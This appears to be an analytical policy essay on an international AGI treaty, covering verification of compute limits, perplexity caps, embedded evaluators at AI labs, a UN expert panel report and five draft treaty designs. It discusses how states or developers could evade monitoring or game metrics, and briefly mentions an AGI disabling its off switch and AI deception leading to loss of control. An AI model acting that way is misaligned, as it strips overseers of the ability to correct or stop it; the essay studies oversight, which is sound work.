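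The cases can't show how likely an AI treaty is. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch episode as a single observation, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. The other cases aren't independent of one another. Washington and Moscow were central to all nine weapons cases, and each set of negotiators borrowed from the last. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification rules since the Second World War, but only two major ones for all other weapons. Beijing has never accepted negotiated limits on the size of its nuclear arsenal, so the record contains almost no evidence of how China behaves under the kind of treaty that Glenn wants it to propose.

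A list of treaties leaves out the agreements that governments never tried to negotiate, which makes success look more common than it was. Governments' motives are also hard to infer from results. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows that the Nixon administration pursued the ABM Treaty both for stability and for advantage over the Soviet Union. A future American or Chinese government might likewise sign an AI treaty because it expects the limits to hurt the other side more.

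Precedents are better for answering narrower questions, such as whether private companies will accept foreign inspectors or whether enemies can share a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that lists historical precedents for each article. It uses them as evidence that governments could carry out its plan, and argues separately that the plan would work.

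## Whether compliance with an AI treaty could be checked

The INF Treaty worked partly because a sensor could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. Inspectors for an AI treaty would need a similar way to check data centres. They could already count the chips in a building if its owner let them in. Finding out what those chips have computed is much harder, especially when the owner wants to keep its methods secret. Developers also keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less computing power.

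The simplest check would be to test the AI products that each country's companies sell. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that this would miss anything a government or company runs in private, such as a system for cyberattacks. It would also reveal little about how developers had trained a model.

### Why most proposals count compute

Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, is easier to find than a copied model or a training method that an engineer knows. Advanced chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. The big developers install the chips by the tens of thousands in buildings with their own electricity substations.

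California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic sums a chip does). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ of these a second, but manages about 40% of that in real training, or 4 × 10¹⁴. So a training run at the threshold needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

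With 100,000 chips, the training run would take 29 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. The chips alone would cost around $3 billion. A developer could use 10,000 chips instead, but the run would take over nine months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that compute is only a stand-in for danger, which is what governments care about. It suggests that an international body would ideally approve a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a particular system is safe, before anyone built the system. Researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for that, so the paper instead uses limits on compute in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

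The same report assumes that governments badly want an agreement. It notes that they might not need one if the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around its models. But that approach would not prevent an American company from losing control of its own system, and it would give Beijing no reason to hold back.

### Seven ways to check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods, which cover the main proposals, by how much help each needs from the country under suspicion. Satellites need none, inspectors need permission to enter, and some checks need changes to AI chips.

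| Method | What inspectors would learn | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | The size of each country's stock, including military chips | A design, though it needs no new technology |
| Supply-chain records | How many chips factories made and who bought them | Chipmakers' output, prices and customers | Companies hold the records, but no treaty body collects them |
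| Satellite and power monitoring | Where large sites are and roughly how big | Little that rivals can't see already | In use |
| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips and how they connect | Layout, security and some engineering | Usable now for simple counts |
| Checks built into hardware | Where a chip is and what it has run | Possibly everything on the chip | Basic features are on sale; versions fit for a treaty are designs |
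| Checks on declared training runs | Whether a run matched its description | Training methods, data and the model | Mostly designs, with small research prototypes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and the purpose of the work | Anything the staff know | Long used for weapons, untried for an AI treaty |

A register and supply-chain records work best together. Suppose factories report making a million chips and owners declare 950,000. The missing 50,000 could complete the run described above in two months, so even a 5% gap is serious. Broken chips and bad record-keeping might explain some of it. But smugglers have also moved restricted Nvidia chips into China, and an unknown number of chips would already be in unknown places when the register began. China also makes its own AI chips, so TSMC's records would cover only part of the total.

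Satellites and power data help find undeclared data centres. The research group Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Governments have better instruments. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites an American intelligence primer on identifying objects by physical traces such as heat and radio emissions. But it is still hard to tell from outside whether a data centre is training AI models or running them for ordinary use.

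On-site inspections can settle some of these doubts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as "currently deployable" and cites an earlier assessment that found no technological obstacle to periodic visits. The main drawback it identifies is that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A 29-day training run, for example, can begin and end between two annual visits.

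The same paper cites a scale of AI audits whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for active deception. The scale's creators consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". An AI treaty between the United States and China would need audits close to that level, because each country would expect the other to try to deceive inspectors.

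### Finding out what the chips did

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed an early solution to the problem of gaps between visits. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described a system with three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
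2. The developer keeps a record of each training run detailed enough to prove how those weights came about.
3. Governments monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can collect a large untracked stock.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1% of a country's registered chips had taken part in an undeclared run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. Sampling from the register can't find chips that are missing from it, so the scheme needs its third part.

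The second part is the hardest technically. An inspector could check a record by repeating the training run, but that would take as much computation as the original. Shavit wanted a way to prove with far less computation that a record is accurate, and treated this as an open research problem. Shavit also aimed to keep the developer's data and methods confidential and to leave consumer computers unaffected.

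Compliance checks built into chips depend on trust in the chipmaker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. A government that suspects a back door in an ordinary commercial chip is unlikely to welcome a chip designed to report to foreign inspectors. American officials would likewise distrust a monitoring chip from Huawei.

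One answer is to put the monitor outside the computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that passes between a data centre's computers and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the code, so the owner can keep the data secret now but can't swap it for something else later. The monitor would be a simple device on a cable, which both countries could examine far more easily than a processor with billions of transistors.

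The method provides evidence that the chips did some work, but inspectors still need a way to confirm that this evidence matches the owner's account of the work and that the work was allowed. The paper does not cover undeclared data centres.

Baker and colleagues try to deal with such weaknesses by arranging more than 20 mechanisms in six "layers", each meant to be enough to verify compliance if the others fail. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each layer had only a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers failed independently, a violation would escape all six about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶).

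The layers wouldn't be fully independent. An undeclared data centre would have no monitoring devices on its chips, so the technical layers would all fail together, leaving only the layers that rely on people. Some of the technology also doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined attacker. Baker and colleagues say governments could "eventually" verify compliance this way if researchers make significant progress on a list of open problems.

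Checking compliance through new chip designs would be difficult under a treaty that Glenn wants within three years. A new design usually takes years to reach customers, and chips already sold would keep working without it. External devices are probably a better option because technicians could attach them to existing machines, but they must first be tested against hostile experts. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that teams act as cheaters and try to defeat each method, much as security companies attack their clients' networks to find weaknesses.

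Interviews require no engineering. Building a frontier model has taken hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. Nuclear history includes cases like Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who exposed Israel's weapons programme in 1986 and then spent 18 years in prison. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors could expect at least as harsh a punishment, so a treaty would have to offer witnesses real protection, perhaps including asylum. Interviews may also become less useful as AI agents take over more of the work of building AI, because fewer people will know enough to report anything.

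### When less compute is enough

Using chip counts to measure danger assumes that dangerous models need many chips. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The models below that threshold include some that advanced the frontier of AI, which makes the assumption look weaker. McCandlish credited many recent gains to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up the search for more of them.

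A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have missed most of one leading company's models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for regulating large developers. A training run of that size takes 10,000 H100s 29 days and about 14 megawatts, which far more sites can manage than a run of 10²⁶. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (a hypothetical but plausible rate), a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years. Roughly 3,000 H100s could do that in a month, so inspectors would be looking for a site that uses no more power than a factory.

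backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements based on compute. The post cites a scheme called Plan A, which would have made new training methods public on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If small clusters are enough, publishing the methods arms everyone. A reply by Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish said "most" models, which leaves room for Anthropic's strongest to have used more than 10²⁶.

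The disclosure undermines limits on single training runs more than limits on a country's total stock of chips. McCandlish still describes compute as an important foundation of AI research, and companies need a great deal of it for experiments before the final run and for serving users afterwards. But the first developer may need an enormous data centre to find a better way to train, while a second that hears about the method needs only enough chips to use it. Limits on total compute could therefore slow discoveries, but they would give less and less protection against imitators.

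Developers have also moved work from pre-training to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of the computing power is used to generate the attempts. This looks much like answering customers' questions to an outside observer, and companies can spread it over many sites more easily than pre-training. A treaty that counted only pre-training would push developers towards a stage that inspectors find harder to recognise.

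Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting compute by its purpose. A company could use only a limited amount for work that makes AI more capable, and could use the rest for safety research, narrow products or access for outsiders. A judge would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because companies will relabel such work as something else whenever they can. The proposal is meant for laws and voluntary commitments by companies. It would be much harder to run between rival states, because inspectors would have to know what every large computing job was for. Westover and Sheffield concede that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which amounts to a cap on total compute. That version would be the easiest to verify, but it would also hold back safety research.

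### Measuring ability with perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the models themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures to begin the comparison, though he acknowledged that they would help competitors.

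Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the piece that came next. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would score 0.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right answer a probability of 37%, and the model that produced the mathematics gave it 47%. The range where OpenAI expects further capabilities would then start at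 about 50%.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become and to have safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

After McCandlish's disclosure, a perplexity limit is attractive because, unlike a compute limit, it would catch a better algorithm that gets more out of the same chips in pre-training. Such an algorithm improves the perplexity score without changing the compute total. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, called perplexity a natural metric for pacing AI.

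METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) also fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one, which would leave diplomats very little time to agree on safeguards first.

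The change of pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw complains that METR left out the most ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI struggled with pre-training for two years, fixed its problems, and then applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. That would produce a sharp drop without lasting acceleration. Broader indices of ability also show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

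Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic sees two problems with a cap. It would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

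Companies can already improve their models a lot with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If governments had capped perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, they would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

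In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a cap would leave out. The paper covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equally good pre-training, and by 13.3 points a year among the best open models as a group. The first rate is 52% of the second, so a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The plausible range is that progress would continue at 35% to 75% of its original speed.

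Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to secret models at the leading companies, particularly if a cap led them to put all their effort into later stages. That effort would probably make the real slowdown smaller. Still, halving the pace would double the time governments have to prepare, and few proposals in this area have a benefit that can be measured so clearly.

Developers might also game a perplexity limit, which is a bigger problem between rival states than between companies that want to cooperate. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is. Developers could surely find subtler tricks. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into pieces and on what it trained on, so scores of 0.75 from an American and a Chinese model may not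 be comparable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of testing on computer code, since newer models train on more of it. Ivanov found that code and ordinary web text gave similar results for open models, which eases that concern, but negotiators would still argue over whose text and which language to use.

Inspectors would need to count chips even if they could measure a model's ability perfectly, because they can't test a model they don't know exists, and companies rarely show anyone the raw model that comes out of pre-training. A workable treaty would probably use compute to find the places where dangerous models could come from, and then test the ability of the models found there, which would require someone to go inside the companies.

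### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders have begun to check AI development from inside a company in the United States. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. In October 2026 the company gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees.

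*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first large assessment under such conditions, examined how much AI is speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

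This is close to the arrangement Coe and Vaynman recommend for arms control, in which a neutral inspector sees everything and reports only the verdict. It shows that a company racing its competitors will admit an inspector if it can control what information gets out. This is an easier case than inspection between rival states, because Anthropic invited METR in and both are American organisations under the same courts. Beijing has no particular reason to believe an American non-profit that vouches for an American company while withholding most of its evidence, and Washington would be no more likely to believe a Chinese non-profit that did the same for a Chinese company.

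Mixed teams of inspectors, or inspectors from countries that neither side controls, could help with trust. The International Atomic Energy Agency works somewhat like this, and lets governments refuse individual inspectors. But secrets are harder to protect in an AI inspection than in a nuclear one, because an evaluator who learns a better training method can pass it on in a single conversation. The evidence that Anthropic redacted was information of this kind. The more AI progress comes from ideas rather than chips, the more a full inspection would reveal what a spy would look for.

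Access also doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together, even though they were experts with broad access and the company was trying to help. If a treaty limited how fast AI may improve itself, American and Chinese inspectors could examine the same files in good faith and disagree about whether anyone had broken it. They would have much less to disagree about if the treaty required them to count chips instead.

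## What expert panels and draft treaties propose

Governments have not yet written any rules for AGI, so inspectors have nothing to check. The proposals so far come from researchers, campaigners and retired diplomats, and range from a seven-page request for a framework convention to a fifteen-article agreement that would allow military strikes on AI facilities. The more detailed proposals are easier to judge because they specify what they would forbid, but they are harder for governments to support.

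### The Millennium Project's survey

According to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), Glenn's organisation began collecting views on AGI in 2023 with money from the Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The organisation drew up 22 questions and gathered opinions from 55 people it considered leading thinkers on AGI. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Glenn describes these people as experts "such as Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk" who address the questions.

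The Millennium Project's *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023) reports that researchers interviewed about 25 of the 55 experts and documented the views of the other 30, with some of the views taken from online statements. This is a good way to identify the issues, but the 55 did not all answer the same questionnaire, so there is no meaningful count of how many held each view.

The second phase of the Millennium Project's study was a "Real-Time Delphi", an online survey in which participants can read each other's comments and change their answers until it closes. The Project recruited people through its national branches and other contacts. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in during the last weeks of 2023, and 229 answered at least one question. They rated 41 possible requirements for governing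 AGI (Glenn's later book counts 40) and five models of global governance.

Participants supported rules for how an AGI should behave much more strongly than measures to enforce compliance. Three quarters gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to a rule that an AGI must not disable its off switch, and almost as many did so for a rule that it must never pose as a person. Only 57% gave such marks to a requirement to comply with a possible UN convention, 47% to unscheduled inspections, and 38% to a power to intercept chip sales to serious repeat offenders. Learning from the checks in the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties ranked last, at 28%. Asimov's laws of robotics got top marks from 60% of participants, which is a reason to have less confidence in the ratings.

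The next table shows how effective participants thought each model would be. Between 179 and 190 people rated each one.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A joint body of governments, companies, academics and campaigners, with narrow AI systems doing much of the monitoring | 50% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some tasks to existing international bodies | 46% | 24% |
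| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few supervised centres, open to all treaty members | 42% | 36% |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

The winning model, which the Project calls a "TransInstitution", got 90 high ratings, and the UN agency got 85. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Nearly as many people gave high ratings to an AGI that nobody owns, which is close to the opposite of what Glenn wants.

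The survey shows which ideas appeal to people in Glenn's network and what objections they raise. It can't show that governments would accept a governance model, or that one would work, because participants were only guessing about the latter. Most of the questions about requirements were about what a UN agency should do, on the assumption that there would be one. They also covered only non-military AGI, which leaves out the systems Washington and Beijing probably fear most in each other's hands.

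The written comments are often more useful than the scores. One participant warned that an attacker could use an AGI's off switch against it. Another objected that nobody can prove a system is safe while the term "safety" is so vague, and suggested starting with red lines, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves. Red lines appeared again two years later in a report for former presidents of the General Assembly.

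### The report for the Council of Presidents

In September 2024, The Millennium Project and two partner organisations sent the UN General Assembly's incoming president an open letter with 230 signatures. The signatories wanted a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention with separate parts on narrow AI and AGI (Angelica, 2024, *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*). In its Seoul Declaration the same year, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) called for an expert panel on AGI to give the Assembly a framework and guidelines to consider.

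Glenn chaired the panel. The other eight members were:

- Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a pioneer of modern AI and winner of the Turing Award
- Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley
- Xue Lan, a Chinese scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University
- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute
- José Jaime Villalobos, a Costa Rican specialist in international law
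- Renan Araujo of Brazil
- Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea
- Mariana Todorova, who chairs The Millennium Project's Bulgarian branch

The panel released its report on 28 May 2025 and submitted it to the Assembly's president, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The members asked for a session of the General Assembly on AGI, to discuss four proposals that Glenn summarises in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*:

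1. A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and give governments early warnings.
2. An international system would identify best practices and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy.
3. A framework convention would set shared objectives, with "flexible protocols" for managing risks and distributing benefits.
4. A feasibility study would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency.

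The Dutch version of the report, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, gives a little more detail about the convention. The convention would define tiers of risk, each with its own level of international action, from technical standards and licences up to joint research facilities for more dangerous AGI. It would also set red lines for developers. The panel does not say where any of these boundaries would lie.

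A 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues shows how risk tiers could work. As Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe it in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, only a joint international laboratory could develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop AI above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. Risk is hard to measure, so two governments could agree to these rules and still disagree about which tier a particular model belongs in.

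Certification faces the same difficulty. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government, has said that such tests can't yet certify a system as safe. The tests therefore couldn't yet justify a UN safety certificate. An observatory looks easier, because it could be useful even if its warnings were uncertain.

Villalobos and his co-author Matthijs Maas had already warned that a framework convention on AI might be too broad. They advised negotiators to list the protocols at the outset, set deadlines for negotiating them, and specify early how to verify compliance. The panel's report, which Villalobos helped write, does none of this. Nine people from nine countries, one of them Chinese, may have found it easier to agree on a general text.

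NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* presented the report as a warning from the United Nations, which gave it more authority than it had. The Assembly had not voted on it, and the panel's members served in a personal capacity, as The Millennium Project makes clear. Xue's name on the report does not commit Beijing to anything. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), an article on the technology blog dw2, compares the Council to Britain's House of Lords. The comparison overstates the Council's power, because the Lords can amend and delay laws, while the Council has no part in the Assembly's decisions.

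### What came of it

When the panel released the report, The Millennium Project expected official UN briefings within months. In September 2025 Glenn went to New York, where the Council adopted a declaration that mentioned AGI. Glenn (2025) wrote in *Mini Trip Report* that arrangements were under way to brief member states. The Millennium Project (2025) hoped that an informal group of countries would take the lead.

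That same week, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at leading AI companies, called on governments to agree on AI red lines by the end of 2026, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).

On 16 March 2026 the Club of Rome, a network known for its 1972 report on the limits to economic growth, published a letter to the Assembly's president, the Secretary-General and the heads of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) lists more than thirty signatories. Most of the people named in the *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* are members of the Club or academics in fields such as economics and futures studies. Glenn was the only member of the AGI panel who signed. The signatories asked for a special session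 on AGI and an AGI working group within the scientific panel. They also asked the UN to distribute the 2025 report to member states and brief them on it, which suggests that little had happened in the ten months since its release.

Glenn briefed the Council again in May 2026. The slides, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), divide AGI into early, middle and late stages. Early AGI matches people across many kinds of thinking, and some people believe it already exists. Middle AGI can rewrite its own code and might arrive in two to five years. Late AGI turns into superintelligence. The stages improve on the single definition of 2023, because a convention could cover existing systems and keep its strictest rules for those that rewrite themselves. But the next steps still included getting member states to request a special session, which the panel had recommended a year earlier.

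The slides also report remarks by Bengio, who co-chairs the UN scientific panel. He regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI, though one group was looking at misalignment, meaning AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Most members were much more worried about current harms, inequality, human rights and the environment. They resisted subjects they considered hypothetical, so he expected them to mention deception by AI but leave out the loss of control it might lead to. The resistance came from ordinary academics as well as people with ties to industry.

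This is Glenn's report of one member's view, and the scientific panel went further than Bengio's remarks suggested. In June 2026 it warned that AI might do catastrophic damage by itself as well as through human misuse, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. But Bengio's account of the members' priorities still matters for a convention, because government delegates would bring many of the same priorities to the talks.

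Villalobos is leading work on a treaty text for the Future of Life Institute, which Glenn's slides describe as a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI. It may have grown out of *International Treaty on the Prohibition of Misaligned Artificial General Intelligence*, a project for which the Institute recommended a $15,000 grant. The project was to study how existing law prohibits other activities that might threaten humanity's survival, then work out what an ideal treaty would look like. As of early December 2026, the Institute does not appear to have published a draft. If the treaty bans misaligned AGI, it will need a test for which systems are misaligned, and no generally accepted one exists.

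### Five designs compared

Other writers have proposed much of the detail that the UNCPGA panel left out. The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its fifteen articles.

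Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which companies could keep building large models unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. They also describe a 2023 scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify whole countries, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

Jane Vaynman, who co-wrote the theory of inspections discussed earlier, and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control won't work because military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into everything. They suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware. Their proposal appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025),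 a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

| | Framework convention (UNCPGA) | Superintelligence ban (MIRI) | Conditional treaty | Certified countries | AI cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of AGI | Training and research that could lead to superintelligence | Large general-purpose models, civilian or military | Civilian AI | Military AI |
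| Trigger | Risk tiers and red lines, not yet defined | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | A compute threshold that safety institutes would set | 10²⁴ FLOP | Military use |
| Inspection | Certification, details open | American and Chinese inspectors on site | Public institutes test models; routine or surprise visits | An international body checks each country's rules | Visible marks or special hardware |
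| Penalties | Not specified | Sanctions, and force as a last resort | Countries must pause dangerous models | Loss of trade | Exclusion from markets |
| Shared benefits | Fair distribution worldwide | Access to AI for permitted uses | Recommended as an incentive | Trade with other members | Government contracts and help for companies |
| Who joins first | UN members generally | United States and China | Must include both | Countries that meet the standards | Leading states and companies |

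Proposed compute thresholds vary widely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets one at 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI prefers 10²⁵, 10,000 times higher. MIRI's proposed ban would begin at 10²⁴, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Under MIRI's ban, developers could keep using existing models but could not train another on that scale.

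MIRI would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored building. At the speed assumed earlier for real training, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner within the chip limit couldn't complete a banned run in any useful time. But MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in four years the same 16 chips could take about three weeks to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today.

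For this reason MIRI also wants to ban research into better training methods, which is probably the most controversial part of its plan. It expects the ban to be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, an advantage that will shrink as AI does more of the research.

An error in the threshold matters less under the conditional treaty, because crossing it leads to an audit rather than a ban. If the threshold is too low, auditors waste time on harmless models. But the treaty then depends on the quality of the audits. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that can answer hard questions about biology can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests dramatic enough to persuade policymakers to step in, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that their systems are safe. The choice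 between these standards could decide whether a treaty between rivals works, because American and Chinese institutes could each approve almost anything if they gave their own country's companies the benefit of the doubt.

### Penalties, exits and shared benefits

MIRI's proposed Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide unanimously. It would approve short-notice inspections and confirm violations, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. As a practical safeguard, each would keep monitoring the other with its own intelligence services and could act on what it found.

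The draft also recognises a right to use narrowly targeted cyber or military force against facilities developing superintelligence, in an emergency or once other measures have failed. Using force against either of the two founders would mean attacking a nuclear power, so in practice the clause would mostly threaten other countries, and their governments would surely notice. The clause might also conflict with the UN Charter, which overrides other treaties and forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

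Trade restrictions are a more believable penalty. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives, partly because Hoffman's team found that trade and finance treaties work best. But neither the United States nor China seems likely to give up a decisive lead in AGI to keep selling chatbots abroad.

Neither the UNCPGA panel nor Scholefield and colleagues' list of provisions covers withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START treaty as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit frontier AI. START had a fixed term of 15 years and let a party leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. MIRI proposes 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to help ensure that it could no longer build superintelligence. A small country might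 comply under pressure, but a superpower leaving because it felt threatened almost certainly wouldn't.

MIRI also sets no end date for the restrictions. Its researchers suggest lifting them after the field has spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agree on methods that work. This makes sense if the danger is as great as they believe, but leaders would have to accept limits without knowing whether they would last five years or fifty.

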